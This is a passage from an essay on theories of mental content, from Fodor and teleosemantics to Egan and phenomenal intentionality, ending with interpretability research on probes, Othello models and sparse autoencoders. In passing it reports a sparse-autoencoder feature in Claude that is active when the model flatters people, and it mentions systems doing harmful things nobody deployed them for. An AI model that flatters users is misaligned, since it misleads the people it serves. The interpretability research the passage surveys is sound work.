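This argument is persuasive against Fodor's fear of irrealism, but some of its examples themselves depend on intentions. A piece of paper is a $100 bill partly because of what people at the Treasury intended, and couches are couches because people made them to sit on. Anyone who worried that intentions had no place in nature should worry about banknotes for the same reason. Stich and Laurence's examples of cats and viruses are better. A molecule on Mars that matched HIV atom for atom would not be HIV without the right ancestry, and ancestry doesn't involve anyone's intentions.

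### A connection that nobody can explain

The argument is less reassuring to a physicalist who fears dualism. Stich and Laurence noted that the mindless Quayle lives in roughly the sort of world that property dualists describe. Papineau's kind of physicalism requires such a world to be impossible under any laws of nature. Stich and Laurence declined to pursue this stronger sense of possibility, which they thought led into a "metaphysical swamp". They saw no reason to believe in such worlds without a plausible argument for them.

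A physicalist could accept the connection between nerve cells and beliefs as a brute truth, one with no further explanation. But dualists also accept brute connections, which they call laws of nature. Physicalists also claim that the connection could not have been otherwise, and it is hard to see how anyone could justify that claim without explaining the connection.

One answer is that identities need no explanation. If a belief *is* a brain state, there is no question why the two go together. But by Place's standard, we have to justify the identity by showing how the brain state accounts for what we knew about the belief, including what it is about. A better answer appeals to causal closure, which could give us reason to think that the physical facts fix what a belief is about even if we can't explain how, just as someone can be sure that a conjuror used no magic without knowing how the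 trick worked. But closure shows this for Kate's belief about Paris only if the belief's being about Paris affects where she goes.

So an unexplained connection does not prove the dualist right, but it leaves physicalists unable to show that the dualist is wrong about content. Kripke's argument weakens their position further. Boghossian argued in 2015 that if Kate definitely means addition, and all the non-semantic facts fit skaddition equally well, then those facts do not fix what she means. Hattiangadi, also drawing on Kripke, argued in 2024 that content does not supervene on the physical. Both are the kind of argument that Stich and Laurence said they had not seen. A physicalist can appeal to Lewis's natural properties or Millikan's purposes, or can agree with Quine that what Kate means is not fully definite. The last reply is consistent, but few people will believe it.

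### Chomsky's doubt

Noam Chomsky did much to make computational explanations of the mind respectable, but he did not think that naturalizing intentionality was a scientific project. Jacob (2010), in *The scope and limits of Chomsky's naturalism*, explains that Chomsky wants to study language and mind like anything else in nature, judging theories by what they explain. Chomsky rejects the further claim that everything mental is physical, because he thinks "physical" no longer has a definite meaning. Descartes had a clear notion of body as something that moves by contact with other bodies. Newton's theory of gravity undid that notion because gravity acts at a distance, and nothing has replaced it. If today's physics is complete, the mind is trivially physical, and if it isn't, we don't yet know what "physical" covers.

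Chomsky's other reason is that people use words to refer to things, but the words themselves do not refer. Someone can say that a bank burned down and then moved across the street, referring first to a building and then to an institution. Someone can also say that London is so ugly and polluted that it should be destroyed and rebuilt 100 miles away, though no single object fits everything the speaker says about it. Referring is thus a human action, and Chomsky regards free human action as a mystery that science may never explain. Linguists see no need to define a relation between the mental representation of "London" and the noises people make in saying it, and he thinks a relation between that representation and the city would be just as useless to them.

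Jacob answers that much thinking is not action. When Ava hears barking and thinks of a dog, she hasn't chosen to refer to anything, so the mystery of free choice does not arise. He also suspects Chomsky of breaking his own rule, since Chomsky objects when philosophers hold the science of language to everyday notions of knowledge or mind, yet uses the everyday notion of freedom to limit what a science of thought could explain. As for physics, Jacob cites Fodor and William Lycan, who doubt that any revolution in the theory of particles would much change our understanding of how nerve cells work.

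One can also restate the question without the word "physical" by asking whether facts that involve no minds and no meanings fix what Kate's thoughts are about. Papineau's version of causal closure already takes roughly this approach, and Newton's discovery does not make the restated question empty. Chomsky's doubt about science is harder to answer. Jacob thinks naturalists have connected intentionality with notions that scientists accept, such as information and lawful correlation. He distinguishes this from showing that a computational model of vision or grammar needs the concept of intentionality and can lead to experiments that use it.

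## What philosophers did when no theory won agreement (2000 to 2026)

Peter Godfrey-Smith took up the problem of mental content in the 1980s, when it looked fundamental and solvable. About twenty years later he wrote that "things have not gone well for the Dretske-Fodor program" and doubted that anyone would ever complete it. A philosopher quoted this remark in a Brains Blog discussion from about 2010, *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* The discussion began with a report that people at Rutgers University, where Fodor taught, took the failure for granted. Frances Egan, also of Rutgers, wrote there that the causal and biological relations that connect a mental state with cows also connect it with undetached parts of cows, and that minor changes to the theories would not help. Dan Ryder, a defender of teleosemantics, replied that it was "happily chugging away".

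Some philosophers responded to the lack of agreement by lowering their expectations of how much a theory of content should explain. Others denied that there is any content to explain, and still others looked for the source of content in consciousness.

### Content for cognitive science

Chomsky had doubted that a science of the mind needs a relation between inner states and things in the world. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), the American philosopher William Ramsey asked scientists who use the word "representation" to show that they need the term. They often say that a nerve cell represents an edge because it fires when an edge is in view. But a gun's firing pin moves when someone pulls the trigger, and nobody thinks the pin represents the trigger. Ramsey argued that a representation must do something that a mere link in a causal chain does not. A map meets this standard, since a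 driver can use its layout to work out a route. He thought inner models could meet it too, but simple detectors, such as those in the frog's eye, do not.

The British philosopher Nicholas Shea tried to say what such work is. His *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) deals only with the states that scientists find in the brain's mechanisms, not with beliefs or conscious thoughts. On his theory, a mechanism must have a task function. It has one if it produces some result from a range of starting points and despite disturbances, and if it still does so partly because it produced that result in the past, through natural selection, learning or the animal's own survival. Its inner states must also be related to the world in a way that helps explain how it achieves the result. The relation can be a correlation, like the one between smoke and fire, or a structural correspondence, like the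 one between a map and a town. A state's content is the condition in the world that figures in this explanation.

One of Shea's cases is rat navigation. The rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, contains place cells, each of which fires when the rat is in a particular spot. While the rat is standing still, cells for neighbouring spots also tend to set each other off, so they fire in the order the rat would visit those spots. Suppose a maze has food at D, and the rat can get there from A through B and C or by a longer route. While it pauses at A, cells a, b, c and d fire in turn, and so does the longer series for the other route. If a later stage of processing picks the shorter series, the rat takes the shorter route. This works because cells that set each other off correspond to neighbouring spots. The series therefore represents a route, and it misrepresents the maze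 if someone has blocked the passage between B and C overnight.

The cells also correspond to anything else with the same arrangement, such as a set of stations on the Paris metro. But the correspondence with the stations doesn't help explain how the rat gets its food, so the cells do not represent stations. This account gives a good answer to Ramsey, because without the correspondence between cells and places it would be a coincidence that the rat takes the short route. Swampman is also less of a problem for it, since he would have no representations at first but would acquire them as he learned and kept himself alive.

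The theory does not fully solve the old problem of indeterminacy, because the explanation works equally well whether the cells represent B as next to C or only as a place from which the rat can reach C. Shea accepts some indeterminacy in simple systems, as Bergman did for the frog. The theory also does not yet cover Kate's belief that Paris is large, which may never have helped her achieve anything.

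Other theorists have stopped relying on the past. Nanay had already defined functions by what would help a creature now, and Buckner looks to what it would learn next. On Buckner's theory, a state is about whatever it tends to track more closely as the animal detects failed predictions and adjusts. The young bird described earlier had a brain state that responded to houseflies, other prey and small dark specks while the bird was learning. If the bird pecks at a piece of grit, it does not get the taste it expected and becomes less likely to peck at grit again. Its state is coming to track food, so the state can already mean "food" even though specks still set it off. The bird can therefore make mistakes during learning without those mistakes becoming part of the content.

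The bird's expectation of a certain taste must also have content. Buckner suggests that simpler contents, from evolution and conditioning, could provide the starting point, so his theory still depends partly on older theories. It also has trouble with Putnam's Oscar. If Oscar visits Twin Earth in 1750 and drinks XYZ there for the rest of his life, none of his predictions will fail, so he will never learn to exclude XYZ from what he calls "water". Either his word applies to XYZ, or its content depends on corrections that chemists will make after his death.

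### Fodor, Rosenberg and Darwin

Fodor had argued in 1990 that selection does not determine whether the frog's signal means "fly" or "speck". In "Against Darwinism" (2008), and in a book with the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini two years later, he used the same case against the theory of natural selection. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Where all the specks are flies, snapping at flies and snapping at specks always go together.
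2. Biologists nevertheless want to say that selection favoured one habit and that the other came along with it.
3. A breeder could favour one over the other by having it in mind, but nature has no mind.
4. Laws about which traits win could also separate them, but there are no such laws, because what wins depends on the circumstances.
5. So there is no fact about which habit selection favoured, and biologists cannot explain traits by what selection favoured them for.

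A child's toy that the American philosopher Elliott Sober described in 1984 shows what is wrong with this. Balls of several sizes fall through layers with smaller and smaller holes, and only the smallest, which happen to be green, reach the bottom. The toy has no mind, and nobody needs a general law about which balls get through. Yet it selects balls for being small and not for being green, since the small balls would still get through if we painted them red.

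Sober's distinction answers the argument against Darwin, but it does less to settle what the frog's signal represents. In his example, colour plays no part in how the balls fall, whereas a fly's darkness and its food value both matter to the frog. On the Brains Blog, Ryder gave the usual causal reply that flies kept frogs alive by being nutritious. Kenneth Aizawa answered that frogs get flies by snapping at dots. He also described a man whose visual system responds to the symmetry of a woman's face. Psychologists think this response evolved because symmetry correlates with fertility, but they say the visual system represents symmetry. Ryder and Aizawa could therefore agree on the history of selection and still disagree about what the frog's signal represents.

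Alex Rosenberg, an American philosopher of biology, published his answer to Fodor in 2013. He accepted that selection cannot produce a state that means "fly" and not "speck", but rejected Fodor's conclusion. He argued that natural selection, and learning that works in a similar way, are the only physical processes that could have built a brain that steers an animal towards what it needs. If those processes cannot produce determinate content, brains do not have any. Rosenberg applies this to people as well as frogs. *Revisiting the Intentionality All-Stars* (Veit 2022) quotes his remark that consciousness is "screaming at us" from cradle to grave that thought is about things, which Rosenberg thinks we should not believe.

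The step from frogs to people is the weak point. A frog keeps snapping at specks of dirt, but Kate can find out that what she took for a fly is dirt and stop believing it is a fly. That is some reason to think her belief was about flies. But her ability to correct herself does not help decide whether she is thinking about rabbits or Quine's undetached rabbit parts, because no discovery about the garden would lead her to say she had found an undetached rabbit part but no rabbit.

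### Doing without content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin take a more moderate position in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013). They argue that naturalists face a "hard problem of content". A tree's rings vary with its age, but this does not make them true or false. If natural selection gave a frog's response the function of catching flies, the response can fail, but a failed response is not a false statement. They conclude that frogs can be directed at flies without representing them as being any particular way. In their view, content, which can be true or false, appears only when people share a language and practices for correcting what they say.

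This seems to make it impossible to learn a language, because a child needs intelligence to join in such practices, and on the usual view intelligence requires states with content. Hutto and Glenda Satne reply that a child who cannot yet speak has the frog's sort of directedness, and that this is enough to start joining in. They hope to combine the approaches based on the mind, behaviour and social practice. Veit asks why three approaches that have each failed should succeed together, and recommends denying that there is content anywhere, in public language or in the mind. Neuroscientists could keep the word "representation", because they often use it only for correlations and similarities.

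Egan keeps talk of content but denies that it describes a special relation between the mind and the world. She summarizes her 2025 book, *Deflating Mental Representation*, in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*. Suppose we can assign numbers to the states of two input groups of nerve cells and one output group so that whenever the input groups are in the states assigned 3 and 4, the output group goes into the state assigned 7, and likewise for other sums. Then we can say that the cells represent numbers and that the system adds. Egan thinks there is little point in asking whether the cells *really* represent numbers, because the description is a compact way of stating how the parts affect one another.

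Egan treats content such as "edge" or "fly" as a gloss, an informal description that scientists add to a causal theory for their own purposes. Once we say that a state in the visual system represents an edge, we can count it as correct when an edge caused it and as a mistake when a shadow did. The causal theory works without this distinction, because it needs only the facts about what goes on in the brain and what usually causes it in the animal's surroundings. She would let a scientist say "fly" when describing the frog's place among other species, "food" when explaining how it survives, and "small dark moving thing" when explaining how it catches prey. The dispute between Millikan, Papineau and Neander would then be a choice between descriptions.

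Orlandi (2026) reviews the book in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation* and presents Egan's view as an alternative both to realism and to treating representations as useful fictions. A reader of Egan's summary objected that a scientist who speaks of a "prey-catching mechanism" has already interpreted the frog. Egan replied that scientists do describe what they want to explain in such terms, but that the explanation need not use them. In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies find Egan's position awkward because it holds that inner states are real representations while their content depends on our purposes.

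A further difficulty is that purposes have content too. If a frog's state means "fly" only relative to what a biologist wants to explain, we have to ask what makes the biologist's aim an aim to explain frogs. Egan extends her view to everyday beliefs and desires, so she would have to answer that the content of the biologist's aim depends on the purposes of whoever is describing the biologist. This dependence is harmless for frogs, because biologists can supply the purposes, but it is harder to see how everyone's thoughts could have content only relative to someone's purposes.

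Amir Horowitz accepts a consequence of this kind. In *Content ascriptions, indeterminacy, and naturalism*, he holds that the concept of content is flawed and that nothing could have content. On his view, statements about what people think or mean are true only relative to a practice of making such statements. He borrows a case from Kripke in which a man believes only one thing about the logician Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness theorem, but someone called Schmidt really proved it. The man's word "Gödel" refers to Gödel if our practice is to trace a name back to its first bearer, and to Schmidt if our practice is to go by the description the man associates with it. Horowitz says the word refers to nobody independently of any practice.

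On this view, Fodor's and Dretske's theories might still be useful as accounts of when we *say* that someone is thinking of a horse. They would leave some cases undecided, but we shouldn't expect a human practice to settle every case.

The usual objection to denying content is that the denial refutes itself, because it would then mean nothing and could not be true. Horowitz suggests that ordinary statements could be true in a sense that does not involve representing anything, for instance by fitting with the rest of our knowledge. That may answer the objection, but Horowitz also faces Boghossian's objection to Kripke's Wittgenstein, since something must settle which practice people are following.

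### Content from consciousness

Many people are more certain that they are thinking of rabbits than that any of these arguments is sound. In 2002 Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued that people can be certain of this because conscious experience itself has content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) describes the theory that grew from this and similar work. Its defenders use "consciousness" to mean what it is like to have an experience, such as seeing red or being in pain. They hold that some experiences are about things just by being the experiences they are, and that all other content derives from these.

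In vision, the easiest case, what it is like to see something seems inseparable from what one sees. A red pen on a table looks red, but also like a thing with a shape and a place in the room. Horgan and Tienson claimed that the same is true of thinking. "Visiting relatives can be boring" may be about going to see relatives or about relatives who come to stay. Horgan and Tienson thought that someone who read it first one way and then the other would notice a difference in her experience, even though she heard the same words in her head.

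They and others then appealed to consciousness to answer Quine and Kripke. A Martian who knew every physical fact about Earth could not tell from them whether Kate is thinking of rabbits or of undetached rabbit parts. But Kate *is* thinking of rabbits, and thinking of rabbits is a different experience from thinking of undetached rabbit parts. So her experience must settle what she is thinking about.

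The argument requires each thought to have a distinctive experience, and reports of such experiences conflict. When Robert Wilson tried thinking that George Bush was president, he had images of one of Bush's speeches. After a short break he had the same thought again and noticed no such experience. Angela Mendelovici, who defends a strong form of the theory, thinks that the experience of thinking is too thin to fix all the contents we ascribe to thoughts. She concludes that, strictly speaking, our thoughts lack the contents it cannot fix. David Bourget agrees that the experience is thin but holds that thoughts can derive their contents from other experiences. On both views, then, the feel of Kate's thinking cannot by itself make her thought one about rabbits rather than rabbit parts.

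People also have beliefs while they are asleep or thinking about something else. The Brains Blog's *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality* calls the theory a "nonstarter" because so much intentionality is unconscious. Defenders have several answers. John Searle held that an unconscious belief is a disposition to have conscious thoughts. But a man may sincerely think, whenever the question comes up, that women are as able as men, and still treat them as if they were not. Most of us would say he has an unconscious belief that contradicts his conscious thoughts. Uriah Kriegel proposed instead that an unconscious state has whatever content an ideally rational interpreter would ascribe to it, given all the facts about the person's experiences and physical states. His proposal revives Lewis's project but includes conscious experience in the interpreter's evidence.

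In *Consciousness Meets Lewisian Interpretation Theory*, the American philosopher Adam Pautz (2021) grants that an experience of thinking that 68 plus 57 is 125 would settle what Kate means by "plus". But he asks how the physical facts determine that she has this experience and not one of thinking about some variant of quus. Her dispositions cannot determine it, because the argument began from the premise that they fit both. That leaves her brain state, together with a basic law that brain states of this kind go with thoughts about plus. Thoughts about friends would need another such law, thoughts about democracy another, and so on. Smart had found it unbelievable that basic laws could connect brain states with sensations, and this theory needs many more such laws.

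Pautz also points out that thoughts could then vary in strange ways. Suppose a man who has no language sees a rock flying at his head, is afraid and ducks. If his judgment is a further experience, separate from his seeing, fear and ducking, he could be judging that a large red cube is standing still in front of him. He would still see the rock and would still duck, and nobody, perhaps not even he, would notice.

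Pautz thinks consciousness matters in a more limited way. He imagines a planet where every object is either black or white on the outside. Each black object has a hidden red core, each white one has a hidden green core, and a chemical process keeps the two colours matched. When a man looks at a black object, his brain state tracks both the black surface and the red core, and it is hard to determine from a causal or biological theory which of them the state represents. We might accept that there is no answer for a frog, but it makes no sense to deny that there is a fact about whether the man's experience is of black or of red.

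Pautz holds that the brain fixes sensory experiences without the help of causal links to the surroundings. Those experiences, together with the causal roles of inner states, help determine what it would be rational for a person to believe, and interpretation of Lewis's kind then assigns contents to the person's thoughts. This view provides better evidence for applying Lewis's principle of charity, and it doesn't require a special experience for each thought. But it still needs an explanation of how the brain produces sensory experiences, and Pautz (2017) argued from the determinacy of such experiences that consciousness cannot be reduced to anything physical.

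### Is the failure evidence for dualism?

The argument from determinacy leads towards dualism even without Pautz's contribution, much as Boghossian's argument about addition did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory of phenomenal intentionality does not imply dualism by itself, but it does when combined with the claim that content is determinate and the physical facts do not fix it. Anyone with good reasons to be a physicalist will reject that claim.

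William Lycan, an American philosopher who had then been a materialist for forty years, thought those reasons were weaker than most of his colleagues supposed. *Giving Dualism its Due* (Lycan 2009) examined the argument from causal closure and questioned the premise that the movement of Kate's arm does not have two independent causes. A dualist could reply that her brain and her immaterial decision always both cause it. Lycan considered this reply silly, but the only evidence he saw against it was that it is less simple. He added that the best argument for dualism now came from intentionality, because of the "dismal failure" of every materialist theory of content. He said these theories dealt only with concepts closely tied to a thinker's surroundings, neglected attitudes whose job is not to represent the world correctly, and could not handle thoughts that were even partly metaphorical. He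 remained a materialist, and admitted that he was not proportioning his belief to the evidence.

Pautz discussed the same argument on the Brains Blog. He wrote that the record of failure "is something and not nothing", but not very strong by itself. Its strength depends on how likely the failure would have been if content could be reduced. Suppose someone in 1975 was 80 per cent confident that a reduction existed. If she also thought there was a 70 per cent chance that philosophers would fail to agree on it within fifty years, their failure should lower her confidence only to about 74 per cent. If she thought that chance was 20 per cent, her confidence should fall to about 44 per cent. The 70 per cent estimate seems more reasonable, because philosophers rarely agree on a theory of anything. Pautz himself had a different main reason for rejecting the causal and biological theories. He held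 that the brain, not the environment, determines what our sensory experiences are like.

Someone who gives up on reduction need not become a dualist. She can say that the physical facts determine content in a way that nobody can explain, or agree with Rosenberg that there is no content. Tortoreto judges the attempt to naturalize intentionality untenable but follows Sellars in explaining content by the rules for using language. Dualists have not explained what makes a non-physical state be about Paris any better than physicalists have explained it for a brain state.

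Philosophers' opinions about physicalism have not changed much. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 51.9 per cent of those who answered accepted or leaned towards physicalism about the mind, and 32.1 per cent accepted or leaned towards non-physicalism. In 2009 the figures were 56.5 and 27.1 per cent, though the later survey covered a wider group. Neither survey included a question about whether the failure to explain content had affected anyone's answer.

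## Reading content from neural networks (2021 to 2026)

Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about Karl and asked how to get from those facts to what Karl believes and wants. Nobody will ever know that much about a person, but researchers can record every number inside an artificial neural network and change any of them. From about 2021, they tried to work out what a network's inner states represent, starting with miniature worlds and games. Philosophers pointed out that these methods resembled the theories of content they had failed to agree on.

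Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) describes an imaginary network called SmartCredit, which a bank uses to score loan applicants. It has 10 layers of 128 units. Each unit combines the numbers it receives from the layer before and passes on a result, its activation, which differs from one applicant to the next. A weight is the strength of the connection between two units, and SmartCredit has about 150,000 of them. If units with activations of 3 and 2 feed into another unit through weights of 0.5 and −0.2, that unit receives 1.5 − 0.4, or 1.1. A program sets the weights by comparing the network's scores with those that human assessors gave in millions of old cases and repeatedly making slight adjustments to reduce the error. When Lucie applies for a mortgage, SmartCredit gives her a poor score of 550. She points to a number in the middle of the calculation, 13,483, and asks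 what it means, but the bank cannot tell her.

### A log of attitudes

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, restates Lewis's problem for computers. The task is to work out a system's propositional attitudes from its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, along with any relevant facts about its surroundings. Chalmers calls this project propositional interpretability and proposes thought logging as a concrete goal. In thought logging, a second system would list the first one's attitudes as they change. The log of a chess program might record the goal of winning, a judgment with probability 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. No log could be complete, because anything that believes it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, and so on. But a log could be limited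 to currently active attitudes. Activations would encode these, while the weights would store standing beliefs, such as that Paris is the capital of France.

Researchers often look only for concepts in neural networks, but Chalmers argues that identifying concepts is not enough. If the concepts of killing and of humans are both active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the whole proposition isn't enough either, because a system that represents a war as having broken out might believe this, suppose it for the sake of argument, or have it as a goal.

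Chalmers thinks a log is possible in principle because a complete theory of content, applied to complete knowledge of a network, would produce one. He admits that no such theory exists and expects the work to take decades. He notes that most existing theories rely on *information*, meaning what a state correlates with or what causes it, or on *use*, meaning what the state goes on to do. Dretske relied mainly on information, and Harman and Davidson mainly on use.

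### Probes and interventions

The two most common ways of studying a network correspond to these two ideas. To find out whether a layer carries information about, for example, a word's part of speech, researchers run the network on many sentences and record the layer's activations. They then train a probe, a small separate classifier, to tell nouns from verbs using only those activations, and test it on new sentences. To find out how the network uses a state, they intervene by changing the activations and observing the effect on the output.

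If representing something means carrying information about it, a successful probe is direct evidence of representation. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, conclude that on such a theory language models face no special barrier to representing the world. They add that the theory needs a looser notion of information than Dretske's to allow for error.

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, combines the two methods. She proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria, which she regards as building blocks for a theory and not as a strict definition:

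1. *Information.* The activations carry information about the property.
2. *Use.* The network uses this information to perform its task.
3. *Misrepresentation.* The activations could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

She measures information by how much the activations *h* reduce our uncertainty about the property *Z*:

*I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)*

*H(Z)* is our uncertainty before we look at the activations, and *H(Z | h)* is what remains afterwards. If a word is equally likely to be a noun or a verb, we start with one bit of uncertainty. The activations carry one bit of information if they remove that uncertainty and none if they don't reduce it. The remaining uncertainty cannot be greater than a probe's average error, suitably measured, so a probe with low error shows that the activations carry at least a certain amount of information. Unlike Dretske's requirement of a probability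 of 1, this measure allows a state to carry information about nouns even if it sometimes occurs in response to verbs.

A tree's rings carry information about its age, but the tree doesn't use that information. To test whether a network uses the information its activations carry about a property, Harding would change the activations so that no plausible probe could recover the property as well as before, then check whether the network did worse at its task. The change must affect nothing else, which is difficult because the same activations carry information about many properties at once. To illustrate how a network might misrepresent something, she imagines a language model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, giving it the activations that go with a noun should correct the judgment.

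*Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts nearly the same criterion of information and a similar one of use, but drops misrepresentation on the ground that a test for representations doesn't need it. Chalmers also holds that a theory of content must allow for the possibility of error, but that this possibility doesn't fix what a state means. This seems right, since a state that carries information and guides behaviour can normally mislead the system. But that doesn't determine which of its occurrences are errors, which was the disjunction problem.

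### A network that predicts Othello moves

The best-known application of these methods is to the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on lists of the squares played in each game, in order. The model received no rules and no picture of the board, but it learned to predict a legal next move.

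After the network was trained on 20 million randomly generated games, its first choice of move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. It could not have been reciting games from memory, because the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent when the researchers left out every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes, which only take a weighted sum of the activations, were wrong more than 20 per cent of the time. Probes with one more layer were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time at best, but about 26 per cent of the time on an untrained network. The comparison matters because a probe powerful enough to compute the board itself from traces of the moves would have done well on the untrained network too.

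In the interventions, Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe's output showed that a single disc had changed colour. They then let the network finish computing and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The intervention reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked even for positions that no legal game could reach, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

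By Harding's criteria, the network represents the board. The activations carry information about the discs, and the network uses it to choose moves. After an intervention, it also misrepresents the real position and predicts moves that are illegal there. Errors that arise without an intervention are harder to interpret. If a probe classifies a black disc as white, either the network represents the colour wrongly or the probe has misread a correct representation. One could tell which by checking whether the network's next move would be legal if the disc were white.

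It is less clear that the network represents discs as *black* and *white*. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same network to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. These probes were right up to 99.6 per cent of the time, compared with only about 75 per cent for linear probes for black and white. Adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations changed the predicted moves as effectively as the earlier, more complicated interventions had.

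Anyone who knows whose turn it is can work out a disc's colour from its owner, and vice versa, so the activations carry information about both, just as the frog's signal carries information about both flies and specks. How the network uses this information is a reason to read the content as "mine" rather than as a colour, because which moves are legal depends on who owns the discs, not their colour. The researchers were better placed than philosophers were with the frog, because they could examine and alter the steps between the state and the behaviour. But they found the simpler description only because they thought to test for it.

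The network seems to have a shortcut for finding legal moves in addition to its internal representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, it often identifies the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one at which it represents every square correctly. Altering the represented board still changed its predictions in late positions, so it seems to use both methods. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven different language models on the game and found that all of them had learned the layout of the board, with similar internal features.

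These results are hard to reconcile with Fodor's causal theory. A program generated the 20 million games, so no physical discs caused anything in the network. Shea's theory fits the results better, because the correspondence between the activations and positions in the game explains why the network predicts legal moves.

### From squares to sentences

A thought log would need to cover more than a fixed list of squares. In 2021 Belinda Li and others trained probes on a network that was given short descriptions of a small world, and could recover facts such as that a chest contained a key. But each fact needed its own probe. Feng and others avoided this in 2024 by training one probe to pick out names, another to pick out countries, and a third to identify which name the network had linked to which country. Chalmers explains that the three probes can be used together to identify the proposition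 that Greg lives in Italy, even if no one trained a probe for it.

Another method relies on use alone. Meng and others (2022) gave a language model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", disrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that it no longer answered "Paris", and then restored the original activations in one layer at a time. Restoring the last layer before the output did most to bring back the answer, as one would expect, but restoring certain activations in a middle layer had the next largest effect. They then retrained that middle layer, and the model said that the tower was in Rome and even advised people to fly to Rome to see it. However, Chalmers notes that the altered model still did not mention the Eiffel Tower when given the words "Rome has a tower called". A person who believed that the tower was in Rome would make the connection in both directions, so the researchers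 seem to have changed something narrower than a belief.

A probe's accuracy also depends on where in the text it is applied. Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, studied language models as they reasoned through grid mazes. They chose positions in the text with the Jacobian lens, which estimates what words a model is poised to produce at a given point. At those positions, a linear probe on one model identified the next move 80 per cent of the time, compared with 65.5 per cent for a probe trained and tested at random positions and 25 per cent for guessing. Researchers who probe the wrong positions can therefore mistakenly conclude that a model lacks the information.

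### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that can find concepts nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe finds only what someone has trained it to find. It takes the activations of one layer, perhaps 10,000 numbers, and rewrites them as a far longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, while keeping enough information to reconstruct the originals. In 2024 researchers applied one with 34 million entries, or features, to the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. About 100 features were active at a time, and just under half seemed to have a meaning that people could recognise. One was active for text about the Golden Gate Bridge and for pictures of it, and when the researchers amplified it, Claude kept talking about the bridge.

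Here, too, information and use suggest the same content. But other bridges can also activate the feature, so it might mean "Golden Gate Bridge" and sometimes be active in error, or mean "bridge of a certain sort" and involve no error. Not every feature corresponds to a concept. One feature is active when Claude flatters people, and Chalmers points out that someone can flatter without having a concept of flattery. Above all, the features supply parts of thoughts but do not show how the parts combine, so they are not enough to distinguish "kill humans" from its negation.

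By 2026 sparse autoencoders were a standard tool with well-known faults. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) reports that when researchers train the same autoencoder twice on the same data from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the features match. A feature that seems to mean "starts with S" may fail to respond to "short" because a feature for that particular word responds instead. A larger autoencoder may also split one feature into several. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to treat the features as one workable way of dividing up the activations rather than the true one. A probe may work better when researchers already know which concept they are looking for.

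Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that a network must have a single true division. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which level is the real one, and different divisions of a network may suit different purposes. That is a good answer if the aim is to control what a network does, but it is less satisfying for thought logging. Two autoencoders might produce different logs of the same network, much as Quine's two linguists produced different translations of the same speaker. Dennett could accept both logs if both predicted the network's behaviour well, but an intentional realist would want to know which was correct.

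### What the surroundings contribute

Cappelen and Dever think that researchers who look for content inside a network are mostly looking in the wrong place. They compare this to trying to find out why money is valuable by examining the atoms, molecules and threads of a dollar bill. A bill is valuable because of what people do with it. Likewise, they argue, SmartCredit's "550" is about Lucie's creditworthiness because of the network's history and its place in the bank's practices. With different training data, the same initial network could have learned to predict people's favourite films.

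Cappelen and Dever do not think that philosophers can simply apply existing externalist theories, because these were made for humans. Theories that appeal to natural selection, for example, do not fit SmartCredit, which has no ancestors. They propose to keep the general pattern of externalist explanations and remove what is peculiar to humans.

The comparison with money works better for the final score than for the number 13,483, which nobody at the bank uses. It also doesn't undermine the Othello experiments, because knowing the network's history would not have told anyone which activations to change to flip a disc. Cappelen and Dever allow that internal states partly determine content. A reasonable view is that experiments on internal states show what each state does, while the network's history and surroundings help determine what each state is about.

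Some philosophers have adapted teleosemantics to AI by treating training as the counterpart of natural selection. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, argues that functions should instead be based on present use. If people use a chatbot to answer factual questions, that is its function, even though its makers trained it to predict the next word. The function of a part of the chatbot is then whatever it does to help answer those questions, even if the engineers don't know about that part. For example, the Romans made concrete that lasted in seawater without knowing that it contained minerals that resist cracking, but on this account resisting cracks was still the minerals' function. A part misrepresents when it fails to carry the information it is supposed to carry.

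This suits engineers who want to know why a product fails at its job. It would be circular as an account of content in physical terms, because it explains the content of a network's states by what people intend. It also ties content closely to the user's purpose. If someone deployed the Othello network only to generate passwords, keeping track of discs would no longer serve its purpose, and its states would presumably stop representing discs even though nothing inside it had changed. When a system does something harmful that nobody deployed it to do, the states responsible may have no such function, though those are the states people would most want to interpret.

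Chalmers accepts that externalism makes a log harder to produce. If Putnam is right about Oscar, a system's thoughts about water depend on what liquid is around it. The log could take facts about the surroundings into account. Or it could be limited to narrow content, which depends only on what is inside the system, with "the clear liquid around here" in place of "water". Narrow content is often enough to predict what a system will do.

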